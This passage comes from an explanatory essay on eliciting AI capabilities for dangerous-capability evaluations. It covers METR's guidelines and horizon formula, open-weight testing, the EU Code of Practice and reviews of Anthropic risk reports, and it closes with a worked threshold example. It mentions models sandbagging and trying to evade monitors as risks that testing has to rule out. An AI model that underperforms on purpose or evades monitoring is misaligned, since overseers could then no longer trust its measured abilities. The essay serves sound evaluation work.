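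It makes sense to count some failures as successes in a safety test, though not in a competition between models, because someone else could easily remove the obstacle. But even a failure that METR labels real doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. The label means only that nobody has an obvious fix, and a much better harness might provide one.

METR also lists signs that an evaluation has gone wrong. If repeated attempts at one task score 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, the instructions may be ambiguous or the harness may be crashing. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. If excluding or rerunning some attempts lowers the total score, someone may be trying to make the model look safe.

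At the end of the evaluation, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. METR recommends checking this later by having another team try to beat the score. When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way, and it called its recommendations informed guesses.

A companion protocol from METR (2024) shows how a modest elicitation gap can become a large error. It groups tasks into levels, numbered from 0, and each level contains tasks that take people four times as long as those in the level below. Adding the success rates across levels gives a number L, and the model's horizon in hours is

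H = 4^L / 60

In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels and on none at higher levels. L, the sum of these rates, is 3.34, and the horizon is 1.7 hours. If a better harness raised the fourth rate from 50% to 75% and the fifth from 10% to 35%, L would rise by 0.5 and the horizon would double to 3.4 hours.

Outside testers often have to trust what the developer tells them about elicitation. METR based its risk assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on its own tests and the model's reasoning traces, and partly on what OpenAI told it about the model's training, elicitation and expected abilities. A tester without the weights can't check whether a day of fine-tuning would have changed the result.

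Developers also have to allow for progress between tests. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind planned early warning tests that a model would pass some time before it became dangerous. It aimed to repeat them after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

Publishing a model's weights needs the most demanding test, because the developer can't take them back. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, two areas where misuse could do great harm. The trained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both areas. In biology, it was at most slightly more capable than other open models.

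For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the training revealed skills or taught them, since anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model. OpenAI's researchers were probably more skilled than most people who might misuse the model, so this was a strong test for 2025. The result is less reassuring about what someone could do with the same weights and training methods developed several years later.

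The EU's AI Act makes some elicitation compulsory by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show compliance. Signatories commit to matching the elicitation that realistic misusers could manage, and to giving the model tools and harnesses like those it will have when deployed. This is close to Clymer's human-bounding standard. The code also calls for methods that reduce the risk of sandbagging, but evaluators have no agreed way to show that they have ruled it out.

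### Low risk because of low ability

Some current judgments about catastrophic risk depend heavily on elicitation. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned behavior. Their best guess was that the claim was right, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or alignment training.

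An argument that a model won't cause a catastrophe can rest on alignment, meaning that the model wouldn't try, or on limited capability, meaning that it would fail if it tried. The evidence for limited capability is that models have failed at relevant tasks, such as evading monitoring. If they failed because of a poor harness or sandbagging, the risk could be higher than the rating suggests, even if the models haven't changed.

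Safety arguments that rely on safeguards don't entirely avoid this problem. Developers often test a monitor by having a model try to get past it, and if they elicit that model's capabilities poorly, the monitor looks more effective than it is.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. They ran no elicitation of their own, so their agreement adds a second opinion about the argument but no evidence about what the models can do. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

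Limited ability also becomes a weaker reason for reassurance as models improve. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR assessed the August report with much more access to internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

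By then, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is. Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, no amount of elicitation on that test can show what the model can't do. Testers need harder tasks, which take longer to write and run, or other evidence, such as how much the model speeds up real research. The full title of METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

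### Standard prompts and maximal effort

Many evaluators still give every model the same prompt, for good reasons. If each developer elicited its own model as hard as it could, the scores would partly reflect the size of each developer's elicitation team. A fixed procedure also lets people follow progress over the years, and it takes fewer attempts. Running a 500-task benchmark once takes 500 attempts, while a serious search can take tens of thousands. Most people type a request once and use the answer, so the best score after 50,000 attempts is a poor guide to what they will get.

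The last of these is a strong argument for evaluations of what ordinary users experience. It doesn't apply to misuse, where the most determined user matters more than the typical one.

Giving every model the same prompt can make a comparison unfair, because the wording may suit one model better than the others. Earlier studies found that changing a prompt's layout or wording could reverse a ranking. Evaluators can compare models more fairly by giving each one the same search method and budget and letting the resulting prompts differ. This still favors models that respond well to that kind of search, but the bias is less arbitrary than that of a single prompt.

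Evaluators can also combine the two approaches. If a model passes a danger threshold with a standard prompt, the tester needn't search further. If it scores close to zero even with several quite different prompts and a working harness, a long search may not be worth the money. Elicitation matters most for scores in between. METR's comparison of harnesses suggests a similar routine for tracking progress, in which evaluators use a fixed harness for regular measurements and occasionally check whether a specialized one does much better.

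### A score of 32% against a threshold of 50%

Suppose a developer has promised extra security for any model that can solve 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. With one prompt, a new model solves 32% of 200 practice tasks. The sampling error is about 6.5 points either way, so the true score with this prompt is very likely below 40%.

The testers then improve the procedure, quadrupling the total number of attempts at each step. They include fine-tuning on a separate set of tasks because someone might steal the weights and fine-tune the model themselves.

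| Total attempts | What the testers added | Score on practice tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | One prompt | 32% |
| 800 | Repairs to the answer format and tools | 39% |
| 3,200 | Prompt search | 43% |
| 12,800 | Harness search | 46% |
| 51,200 | Fine-tuning | 48% |

The testers run only the final procedure on 400 held-out tasks. It scores 45% (95% confidence interval 40.1% to 49.9%), a little lower than on the tasks used in the search, which is usual. A tester who stopped here could report that the model is below the threshold.

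But attackers may put in more effort than the testers did. Suppose the developer wants to allow for sixteen times as much effort, which is two more fourfold steps. The last step gained 2 points and the curve is flattening, so allowing 2 points for each further step seems reasonably cautious. This 4-point safety margin raises the estimate to 49% and the top of the interval to about 54%, so the testers can't rule out that the model would reach 50%.

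More tasks would narrow the interval. To bring the top of the interval below 50% after adding the margin, the testers would need to cut the error from 5 points to less than 1, which would take about 9,500 held-out tasks. Running the same 400 tasks again would help less, because the testers still wouldn't know whether those tasks were unusually hard or easy. Under METR's protocol, testers in this position should either keep gathering data, correcting for repeated checks of the result, or treat the model as above the threshold. Here the developer should add the security.

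The margin depends on the curve staying smooth. If the harness has been discarding something the model needs, fixing that mistake could add 20 points, and no one could have predicted that gain from the table. A second team starting from scratch is more likely to find such a mistake than the first team is with another 50,000 attempts.

The developer can also use these numbers to plan the test of its next model. With 400 held-out tasks and the same 4-point margin, a fully elicited score must be below about 41% to stay clear of the threshold. In this test, the first prompt scored 13 points below the final held-out score. If the next model has a similar gap, any single-prompt score above about 28% calls for the full search.
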